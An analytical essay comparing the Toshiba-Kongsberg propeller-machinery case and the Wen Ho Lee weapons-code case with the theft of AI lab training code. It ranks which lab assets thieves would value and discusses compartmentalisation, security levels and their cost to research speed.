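A start-up as small as Linwei Ding's could not have used most of what he copied from Google, but a government can spend far more on making foreign know-how work. Two older cases suggest what a government would need besides the software. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union illegally bought machines, controllers and programs for making submarine propellers. In the 1990s, Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, copied programs for designing bombs, and experts later disagreed in court about how useful they would have been to anyone else.

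### How software took over machinists' work

Propeller noise can give away a submarine's position, and a rough or slightly misshapen blade makes more noise. Blades are hard to make accurately because they twist and curve in several directions at once. A milling machine cuts a blade from a rough metal casting with a spinning tool. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or tilt the tool or the casting.

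A machine that coordinates only two axes has to shape a propeller blade with many separate cuts. Workers then grind away the steps between the cuts by hand and check the shape with gauges. A machine that coordinates five or more axes can keep the tool at the right angle as it moves across the curved surface, which leaves much less to grind.

The machine needs software to do this. A propeller program converts the blade's shape into a long list of tool positions. The numerical controller, a computer attached to the machine, reads the list and drives all the motors together so that the tool follows the intended path.

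Even a good machine leaves small ridges between one pass of the tool and the next. If the tool has a rounded end of radius R and the passes are a distance s apart, the height of the ridges on a nearly flat surface is about

s² ÷ 8R

For illustration, a cutter with a radius of 25 millimetres, making passes 10 millimetres apart, leaves ridges about half a millimetre high. Halving the spacing reduces them to about an eighth of a millimetre but doubles the number of passes. A programmer chooses the spacing once, and the machine repeats it on every blade. A shipyard without such a machine needs an experienced worker to grind each blade by hand to the same smoothness.

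The equipment thus replaced much of the machinists' skill, but people still had to know which blade shapes are quiet, write the programs, and keep a two-storey machine aligned.

### What the Soviet Union bought

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken, 1988), a Norwegian study based on published sources, describes how the deal came about. In autumn 1979 Soviet trade officials asked a small Japanese trading firm to find a supplier. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply four machines that could control nine axes at once and shape propellers up to 11 metres across. The Soviet side insisted on controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker. Nobody has explained why, but Kongsberg had recently made a large delivery to another Soviet site, so Soviet engineers may already have known its equipment.

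The sale broke the rules of COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. COCOM allowed only controllers that could move no more than two axes at once. Both companies declared two-axis equipment to their governments and shipped more capable equipment. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also describes a second batch of Toshiba machines, disguised as drilling machines.

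| What the Soviet Union bought | Supplier | Contract value |
|---|---|---|
| Four nine-axis milling machines | Toshiba Machine | $17.4 million |
| Controllers and programming units | Kongsberg | About $2 million |
| Four five-axis milling machines | Toshiba Machine | $10.7 million |

The figure for Kongsberg comes from Wicken, who also says the company signed the contract on 24 April 1981. King's College London puts Kongsberg's business at $10.4 million, which is suspiciously close to the price of the second batch of Toshiba machines. If Wicken is right, the controllers cost about a ninth as much as the machines they ran, though the machines couldn't have cut a propeller automatically without them.

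The buyers also got help from people who knew the equipment. As the machines arrived in 1983 and early 1984, staff from both companies travelled to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad, where Kongsberg's employees trained the users and got the systems running. The deal included five years of service, which Wicken places in the Japanese contract and King's College London lists with Kongsberg's controllers. Either way, the buyers expected to need the makers' help for years.

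In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*, the charges concerned machine parts and software that the company had supplied after selling the machines. Prosecutors charged only these later supplies because a three-year time limit had passed for the machines themselves. The company paid a fine of about $15,700, and the executives received suspended sentences. The charges show that the shipyard was still getting software from Toshiba Machine after it had the machines.

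All this makes the case a poor model for theft. The sellers wanted their customer to succeed, so they sent instructors and spare parts. A thief who copies an AI lab's code gets no such help unless some of the lab's staff come too.

### Whether the submarines became quieter

American officials said the machines had let the Soviet Union make much quieter propellers. King's College London reports allegations that Soviet submarines became twenty times quieter and that the damage to the US Navy was between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range too wide to be of much use.

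It is also unclear whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale, as American authorities had given conflicting accounts by the time of the 1988 verdict. An American law firm hired by Toshiba to investigate reported that the company's workers had seen similar French milling machines while installing their own in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* quotes an American official's reply that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in". If the official was right, the French machines hadn't been enough. They may have been less capable, or the shipyard may have lacked suitable controllers, programs or training for them.

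Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the propellers they cut could not be heard until they were fitted to finished submarines and taken to sea. Soviet designers had already made the Victor III submarines, which entered service in the late 1970s, considerably quieter than their predecessors. Noise also comes from a submarine's machinery and hull, which Toshiba's machines did nothing to improve.

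*The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's in-house journal by an officer who worked on the affair, gives another reason for caution. It says that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the CIA's findings to argue for much more spending on submarines and anti-submarine technology. Its chronology starts in 1986 with intelligence that the Soviet Union had acquired machine tools, and does not mention any discovery that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

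The Soviet Union certainly got working machines, and it probably made good propellers faster and more consistently with them. But nobody has shown publicly how much the machines quieted its submarines, let alone how much of that came from the software.

### The parts of a weapons code

Weapons designers use computer programs to predict how a bomb would behave. The *Indictment* of Lee in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico defines the main parts and lists what he copied. Source code is the readable program that simulates the explosion. An input file describes one weapon before it detonates, including its dimensions and materials. Data files record how materials behave at extreme temperatures and densities.

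Designers also need test data from real experiments. They simulate a device that has already been tested, compare the prediction with the measurements, and correct the code where it is wrong. Without such comparisons, they can't tell how far to trust the code's predictions.

| Part | Did Lee copy it? |
|---|---|
| Source codes | Yes, for both stages of a thermonuclear weapon |
| Input files | Yes, more than 30 |
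| Data on materials | Yes |
| Test data | Some |
| User manuals | No, according to his lawyers |

Lee moved 19 collections of files out of the laboratory's secure network in 1993 and 1994, copied them to tapes, and made another tape in 1997. The attorney general and the FBI director testified jointly that the ten tapes held the equivalent of 400,000 pages (Reno and Freeh, 2000, *Statement for the Record*). The copying took nearly 40 hours, spread over 70 days.

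### The case that the files carried expertise

Stephen Younger, who was in charge of nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, was the government's main witness on what the files were worth. Reno and Freeh cite expert testimony from the laboratory that the files represented its complete design capability at the time, the product of about 50 years' work. Younger said that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance", but only if someone knew how to use them.

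Younger (2000), in *Written Statement*, argues that no computer can simulate everything that happens in a nuclear explosion, so designers have to leave things out. One of the most sensitive things they know is which approximations are "good enough". Experienced physicists could waste a great deal of time trying combinations before finding one that was both accurate and fast. Hundreds of people had spent decades making those choices for the American codes, using data from over 1,000 nuclear tests. Anyone who copied the codes would get the choices without repeating the search.

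The way Lee had organised the files also made them easier to use. Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia National Laboratories, testified that each design code on the tapes was followed directly by the routines it needed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) quotes his view that they "should not require a lot of additional instruction".

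Some details in the indictment support him. One collection held an index explaining a code's variables and structure, which would have partly replaced a manual. Several others contained the libraries that programmers needed to run a code. Some of the data was in plain text that any computer could read. Lee had also copied a version of one code that ran unchanged on ordinary Sun workstations, so a thief without a supercomputer could have run it. The simulation would have been cruder, because this version left out some of the physics in the version for Cray supercomputers.

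### The case that they were hard to use

*China Spy Plot* (Nelson, 1999) quotes an unnamed American nuclear expert who said it had taken five years just to learn to run the codes. This fits Naur's argument that a program loses value without people who understand it. But the expert didn't say whether a foreign weapons designer would need as long, or how much of the five years was spent learning to design weapons rather than learning the software. The expert also said that even someone who could run the codes couldn't develop a new weapon without testing it.

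Lee's lawyers said that some of the codes contained flaws and would be hard to use without the manuals. Their most effective witness was John Richter, a retired Los Alamos weapons scientist. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continuation of Oversight of the Wen Ho Lee Case* (2001), he compared an input file to part of a recipe, which is useful only to a skilled chef with a proper kitchen and all the ingredients. The files gave a weapon's basic dimensions but not its manufacturing processes, surface finishes or quality controls. He thought their loss would be "marginally harmful, at worst".

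Newspapers had reported Richter's earlier testimony that 99% of the information was unclassified, but he told the senators that the 99% figure applied only to the source codes. He agreed with Younger that some of the data on materials could come only from nuclear tests, and that the weapon designs weren't public. The percentage is a poor measure of value because the secret part may be the valuable part, as in a lab's private fork of a public AI framework.

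The government had a reason to stress the danger because it was trying to keep Lee in jail, but Reno and Freeh pointed out that the defence's experts admitted they had not examined the tapes. In August 2000, Judge James Parker noted the "radically divergent opinions" of distinguished weapons scientists and decided that the government had overstated the value of the files. The Senate subcommittee that reviewed the case thought the government's witnesses made the stronger case.

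### Whether Lee copied test data

Wise's *Lee's Free, But Mystery Remains* reports the strongest claim against the codes' value. According to intelligence officials, the codes were useful only with test data, which Lee had not downloaded, and one expert called each "worthless" without the other.

The indictment contradicts part of this. It says that the 1997 tape included experimental data for a specific modern device, next to the code's own predictions for it. Another file held a program for calculating the power of an explosion, already adjusted to match weapons that the United States had tested. A government chart, Reno and Freeh (2000), in *Nuclear Weapons Restricted Data Downloaded by Dr. Lee onto Portable Tapes*, also lists libraries based on data from real tests. (An indictment is only an accusation, but the two sides mostly disagreed about Lee's intentions and the value of the files,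 not about which files he had copied.)

Some people exaggerated in the other direction. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Wen Ho Lee Matter* (2001), Senator Richard Shelby says that the files contained the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. The indictment lists nothing close to a complete archive of those results. Shelby may have meant only that the data drew on all those tests.

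Lee copied some test data, along with codes and material data already improved using earlier tests. A thief could have checked the main code against at least one real device, but would have needed far more measurements than the indictment mentions to find out where the code was wrong for other designs.

### How the case ended

In September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts against him, unlawfully retaining national defence information. He had spent 278 days in custody, and the judge apologised to him for the way the government had treated him. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Seven of the tapes were missing. Lee said he had destroyed them, and nobody has proved that he gave them to anyone. So, as with Google's documents in the Ding case, we can't see how any recipient used the files.

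Officials handling the case treated Lee's own knowledge as a separate danger. According to the FBI's *Lowe affidavit*, he said he had worked on five source codes at Los Alamos, two of which were classified because they are used to develop nuclear weapons. While he was in jail, prosecutors asked for tight limits on his communications, partly because he might tell someone how to use the information on the tapes. This concern implies that they did not think the files were self-explanatory.

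George Tenet, the CIA's director, said in a statement printed with the 2000 hearings that the files would be almost equivalent to a graduate course in weapons design, but that their value depended largely on who received them. A country would also need nuclear material, the technology to build the device and engineers who could turn it into a deliverable weapon. Younger listed much the same requirements.

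### How far AI training code resembles these cases

Specialists believed, and the buyers' contracts imply, that the software in both cases was most valuable as part of a set. The Soviet shipyard got programs, matching machines and people to teach its staff. Lee's tapes held codes, designs and data that belonged together, but came without instructors or factories. Nobody tested this belief by comparing a recipient who had the whole set with one who had only the software.

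Younger's point about approximations applies well to AI, because a lab's configuration files also spare a thief much of the search for working settings. Like test data, the lab's experiment logs let a newcomer check whether the software is behaving as it should.

A weapons code only predicts how a bomb would behave, so its owner still has to build the bomb, whereas a training framework makes the finished product, a file of weights. An AI thief needs chips, electricity and training data, but nothing like Richter's kitchen full of rare materials and precision tools. In this respect a training framework is more like the propeller program, which also controlled the equipment that made the product. But the Soviet buyers received controllers and machines that the sellers had matched to each other, while an AI thief may have to adapt the code to different chips.

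Testing is also much easier in AI. Younger thought that without nuclear tests, no country could reproduce the information on the tapes quickly enough to achieve strategic surprise, however much it spent. Such tests are hard to hide, and China had promised not to hold any. Someone who steals training code can train a small model in private, check the result and try again the next day. Without the experiment logs, the thief would need more computing time but could still use the code. Knowledge that appears only in the largest runs would be harder to recover, because few organisations can afford to repeat them.

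The expert's five years of learning probably don't apply to AI codebases either. Far more people know how to train large models than know how to design nuclear weapons, and much of the relevant software is public. AI agents can also work out some of what a missing manual would have explained, as they did for research code in the ReproBridge experiment. A rival lab would probably need months at most to understand a stolen framework, although nobody has tested this on a leading lab's private code.

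A country that took five years to learn the Los Alamos codes would still have had something valuable at the end, because the properties of plutonium don't change and measurements from old tests can remain useful for decades. AI training code, by contrast, can be out of date within months.

According to Reno and Freeh, only two secure computer systems in the world held the complete collection before Lee made the tapes. His copying also created a danger that the separate files had not posed, because one person could now carry much of the collection. An AI lab takes a similar risk if it keeps its training code, final settings and experiment logs in one place and lets the same employees copy them all.

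## Expert judgement on which codebases most need protection

Security specialists disagree about whether an AI lab should give priority to protecting its model weights or its technical know-how. None of the main studies ranks the parts of a codebase by how much protection they need, so a ranking has to combine the specialists' judgements with evidence from experiments, leaks and court cases.

### Weights first or know-how first

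*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, gives two reasons for starting with weights. First, a thief who has the weights avoids the whole cost of training and can run the model cheaply. Second, weights are easier to guard. They fill terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read the files directly, whereas a model's design is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it. RAND left source code out of the study but acknowledged that it matters too.

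Only the first reason shows that weights are worth more than code. It is sensible to begin with weights because they are easier to guard, but that doesn't make code less valuable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took a different view the same year in the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do China little good, but that labs were already developing the methods for much more powerful systems. He called protecting these secrets "arguably even more important right now" and estimated that stealing them would be worth as much as having a cluster at least ten times as large. He expected weights to become critical later, once models could do AI research themselves, so his disagreement with RAND is partly about timing.

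The tenfold estimate depends on how far ahead the victim is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If a lab is m months ahead purely because of better methods, stealing all of them would multiply the value of the thief's computing power by about

2^(m ÷ 8)

On this trend, a six-month lead gives a 1.7-fold advantage in efficiency, a one-year lead gives 2.8-fold, and a tenfold advantage takes about 27 months. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead. But the trend measures only efficiency, and he thought the most important secrets would be methods that make new abilities possible.

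He also warned that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within one to two years. One method he had in mind was reinforcement learning. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems. OpenAI had already shown a reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports an accusation that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which doesn't require stealing code. A capable rival can evidently catch up on an important idea quickly without stealing it, so theft would save it less.

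Later writers have mostly given know-how more attention. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights. That suggests extra effort would help most on algorithmic secrets, but it does not show which asset is worth more. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against espionage, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

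Publicly known thefts also give reason to protect know-how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, while Linwei Ding had taken thousands of pages of Google's designs. Labs may guard weights better, designs may be easier to take, or thefts of weights may have gone unnoticed or unreported.

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) rates the security of model weights and the security of secrets separately. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race between American and Chinese AI developers. Dean defines each month's most important secrets as ten kilobytes of text and counts the loss of one kilobyte, fewer than 200 words, as a serious leak. The weights would take up about two terabytes, which is two billion times as much as one kilobyte, although Dean puts the difference at around a million times.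 In the scenario, China steals an American model's weights in early 2027, and the leading American company doesn't secure its secrets against the strongest attackers until 2028. Dean consulted security professionals through anonymous polls, but the ten kilobytes are a definition, and nobody has measured how much of a lab's know-how would fit into them.

### What RAND's second study found

RAND returned to the subject in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study of algorithmic insights. Sella Nevo, who had led the work on weights, was a co-author. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in May 2025, half of them in person, and the team interviewed eight experts at greater length. Most specialised in security, and only one listed participant specialised in AI research and one in AI safety.

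The study describes an insight by six properties. The examples in the table come from the software discussed in earlier sections.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much someone has to copy or remember | One safeguard value of 0.005, or a framework of 269,000 lines |
| Access | How many staff need it for their work | Most researchers need to submit jobs to the cluster |
| Medium | Where the lab keeps it | A failed experiment may appear only in the logs |
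| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it | Customers can see much of what a coding agent does, but not a data mix |
| Transferability | How well it works in other systems | A deduplication tool moves easily and a kernel doesn't |
| Shelf life | How long it stays ahead of what others have | Each new Nvidia chip has needed a new attention kernel |

The first four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much a thief would want it. Shelf life depends on how soon something better replaces the insight and how soon somebody else discovers it.

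Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight gives the thief the capacity to build models, generation after generation. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models much better at following instructions. Anyone who had stolen it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

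This advantage depends on the thief's resources. A training recipe is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to carry it out, as the case of Ding's tiny start-up suggests. A thief who lacks these could still sell the recipe to someone who has them.

The team did not try to measure the harm from any particular theft or rank the assets. It left each organisation to decide which insights are sensitive and how strongly to protect them. A lab might reasonably choose the second-highest level of protection for its weights and a much lower one for its know-how. The study can therefore help a lab protect its graders, for example, but it can't help the lab decide whether they deserve more protection than its kernels.

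### Secrets small enough to tell someone

Several workshop participants said that some of the most valuable insights are small enough to leak in a casual conversation. One example is the attention mechanism central to modern language models. The study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally say too much.

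This is a good argument against concentrating on code, because a lab could secure every repository and still lose its best idea in conversation. But an idea alone is often not enough. In Owen and Bye's experiment, AI agents that had the text of the SDPO paper couldn't match its published result. People with more experience might have done better, but they would still have had to find settings that worked.

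People can easily pass on a general method, a surprising result or a warning that some approach fails in conversation, but exact numbers are hard to pass on that way. Olmo's training mix assigns a proportion to each of 480 groups of web pages. At ten characters each, the list would fill about five kilobytes, or a couple of printed pages. Nobody is likely to memorise it, but it is small enough to copy without anyone noticing. Amodei's "few lines of code" would be similarly easy to copy unnoticed.

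Files of this size deserve more attention than either side of the debate gives them. They include final settings, mixing proportions, prompts for grading models and summaries of experimental results.

### A ranking for three kinds of thief

The scores below are an inference from the evidence in earlier sections, and no expert has endorsed them. Each asset gets a score from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on four measures:

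- **Build cost:** what the thief would have to spend to get something as good without stealing it. It is low if the thief already has an equivalent or can get one free.
- **Readiness:** how quickly the thief's own staff could use the copy.
- **Portability:** how well the copy would work on the thief's chips and at the thief's scale.
- **Shelf life:** how long the copy would stay useful to that thief.

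Multiplying the four scores gives a total of up to 81. This makes more sense than adding them, because a file the thief can't run is worth little even if it was expensive to make.

The first thief is a rival lab with the same chips as the victim and a good codebase of its own. The second is a state-backed lab with skilled engineers, somewhat weaker models, and plenty of chips of a different make. The third is a small group that can fine-tune public models but can't afford to train a large one. Each cell lists the scores in this order.

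| Asset | Rival, same chips | State-backed lab, other chips | Small group, little compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs | 3×2×3×2 = 36 | 3×2×2×2 = 24 | 3×1×1×2 = 6 |
| RL environments and graders | 3×3×3×1 = 27 | 3×3×3×2 = 54 | 3×2×2×2 = 24 |
| Data pipeline | 2×2×3×2 = 24 | 2×2×3×2 = 24 | 2×2×2×2 = 16 |
| Kernels | 2×3×3×1 = 18 | 3×1×1×1 = 3 | 1×1×1×1 = 1 |
| Training framework | 1×2×3×2 = 12 | 2×2×1×2 = 8 | 1×1×1×2 = 2 |
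| Evaluation harness | 1×3×3×1 = 9 | 1×3×3×2 = 18 | 1×3×3×2 = 18 |
| Cluster orchestration | 2×1×2×2 = 8 | 2×1×1×2 = 4 | 1×1×1×2 = 2 |

Experiment logs would be most valuable to the rival because they would save it from repeating the victim's trials, and it has people who can interpret the results. It would gain much less from the training framework because it already has one that works. Stolen RL tasks would go out of date quickly, since the rival's models are about as strong as the victim's and would soon solve them all.

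For the state-backed lab, RL environments move to first place because they depend little on which AI chips it uses and stay useful to its weaker models for longer. Kernels drop from fourth place to last because its engineers would have to rewrite them for its chips. The logs also lose some value because their results on number formats or communication speeds may not carry over to other chips, though their results on data should.

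The small group would also get most from the RL environments, followed by the evaluation harness and its private tests. Logs fall to fourth because they mostly concern training runs the group could never afford. Software for managing thousands of chips is almost useless to it. But the group might sell what it can't use, so a lab shouldn't treat it as harmless.

Some of these rankings could easily change. If the RL tasks' shelf life for the rival were 2 instead of 1, their total would double to 54 and overtake the logs. For a newcomer with the victim's chips but no framework of its own, the framework would score 3×2×3×2, or 36, level with the logs. Kernels written for a secret model design would also score higher than ordinary ones. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them gives the same order for all three thieves, apart from some ties.

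Placing the logs near the top is the least tested part of the ranking. Nobody has measured how much faster a team can train a large model when it has another lab's logs. The closest test, in ReproBridge, gave an agent the working folder from an earlier attempt, but the agent only had to reproduce published numbers.

The training framework, kernels and orchestration software don't rank in the top three for any of these thieves, even though they probably contain most of the hand-written code. A lab that protected code in proportion to its length or the engineering effort behind it would probably give the most protection to the wrong code.

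The table measures what a thief gains, which can differ from what the lab loses, as with exclusive RL tasks.

### Keeping the parts separate

Scoring each asset separately hides how much the assets depend on one another. Olmo's mixing proportions, for example, depend on its classifiers. Because of such dependencies, a lab can reduce the value of any one theft by storing complementary parts separately and giving different people access to each.

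Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this compartmentalisation and make it the central principle of their five security levels. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and should stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | How the lab divides its know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | No formal divisions |
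| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments, with software that controls and records access |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 people and $10 million | Separate encryption keys, and two people to approve the most sensitive access |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

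They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. In a lab with no compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the recipe team's leader sends her a summary instead. At level 3, someone cleared to see the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques, and software records the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve the summary, and the copy carries a hidden mark so the lab can trace it. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, and two people have to supervise the handover.

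She gets her answer in every version because she never needed the recipe. The same approach could work for experiment logs. A lab could let researchers look up results relevant to their work without letting anyone copy the entire archive.

Limiting the number of people who can read whole repositories helps too, though perhaps less than one might hope. Dean guesses that up to 1% of the staff with access to an American lab's main secrets might be passing them to another country, a rate loosely based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If each person's chance is independent, the chance that at least one of n people is doing so is

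1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 87% for 200 people, 63% for 100 and 26% for 30. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough. Even a group of 30 would be risky if its members could read everything, so the lab also has to limit each group to part of the whole. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), another research agenda, suggests that clearances, or a similar system for vetting staff, could help companies do this.

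OpenAI lets employees work only on projects for which they have specific clearance, according to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times. While the company was developing its o1 reasoning model, only employees with access to the project could discuss it. These restrictions could protect the details of the training, but not the general idea of a reasoning model, which outsiders could see once OpenAI released o1.

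AI coding agents make these divisions harder to maintain. An agent works best when it can search the whole codebase, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it may then show people material they aren't allowed to see. A lab could avoid this by giving each agent only the permissions of the person using it, though the agent would then be less useful for problems that cross compartments.

Vendors need the same limits. RL environments and graders rank near the top for every thief, and outside companies often make them, as the Mercor breach showed. A lab could have vendors work on its own platform, give each vendor only the material it needs for its tasks, and keep the full history of the grading rules in-house. It makes little sense to hold employees to level 3 while a contractor with the same files works at level 1.

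### The cost to research speed

Security levels 1 and 2 should hardly slow a lab down, because they mostly consist of ordinary good practice. Staff would start to notice restrictions at level 3. At levels 4 and 5, a lab would have to change how it works, including by limiting remote work and travel, and some measures would take years to prepare. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong protection was useful and expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it. Only one of them was an AI researcher, so the people who would lose the most time to these rules had little say.

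No one has published a good estimate of that lost time. Situational Awareness uses a 10% slowdown as an example and argues that the United States would do better to build its advantage at 90% of full speed and keep it than to build it at full speed and have it all stolen. This makes the choice look too easy because it compares perfect security with none.

Suppose instead that a lab has a six-month lead over a foreign rival and that one theft would wipe it out. Working 10% more slowly costs the lab 1.2 months of progress a year. The restrictions protect its lead only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than

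1.2 ÷ 6 = 20 percentage points

With a two-year lead, the restrictions would have to cut the chance of theft by five percentage points. If a theft would transfer only half of the six-month lead, they would have to cut it by 40 points. The last case may be the most realistic, because a stolen codebase rarely transfers everything.

The lab would also fall 1.2 months a year behind domestic competitors that didn't adopt the same rules. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, since every lab might accept the delay if the others did too. This is a reason for governments to set common rules, though they would first need a better estimate of the delay.

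The delay would also depend on what the lab restricts. Experiment logs are among the most valuable things to steal, but researchers need them to avoid repeating old mistakes. Hugging Face's engineers, for example, used both an older run's results and the framework's code to trace the fault in SmolLM3's random seeds. If different people had held the logs and the code, finding the fault might have taken longer, and the faulty run would have kept using chips in the meantime.

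A lab could limit the damage by leaving most of its framework, kernels and orchestration code open to the engineers who work on them, under ordinary level 2 protection. It could save the stricter rules for complete experiment archives, final data mixes, quality classifiers and graders. Those rules would also cover code for secret model designs and any framework that a well-funded newcomer with the same chips might want.
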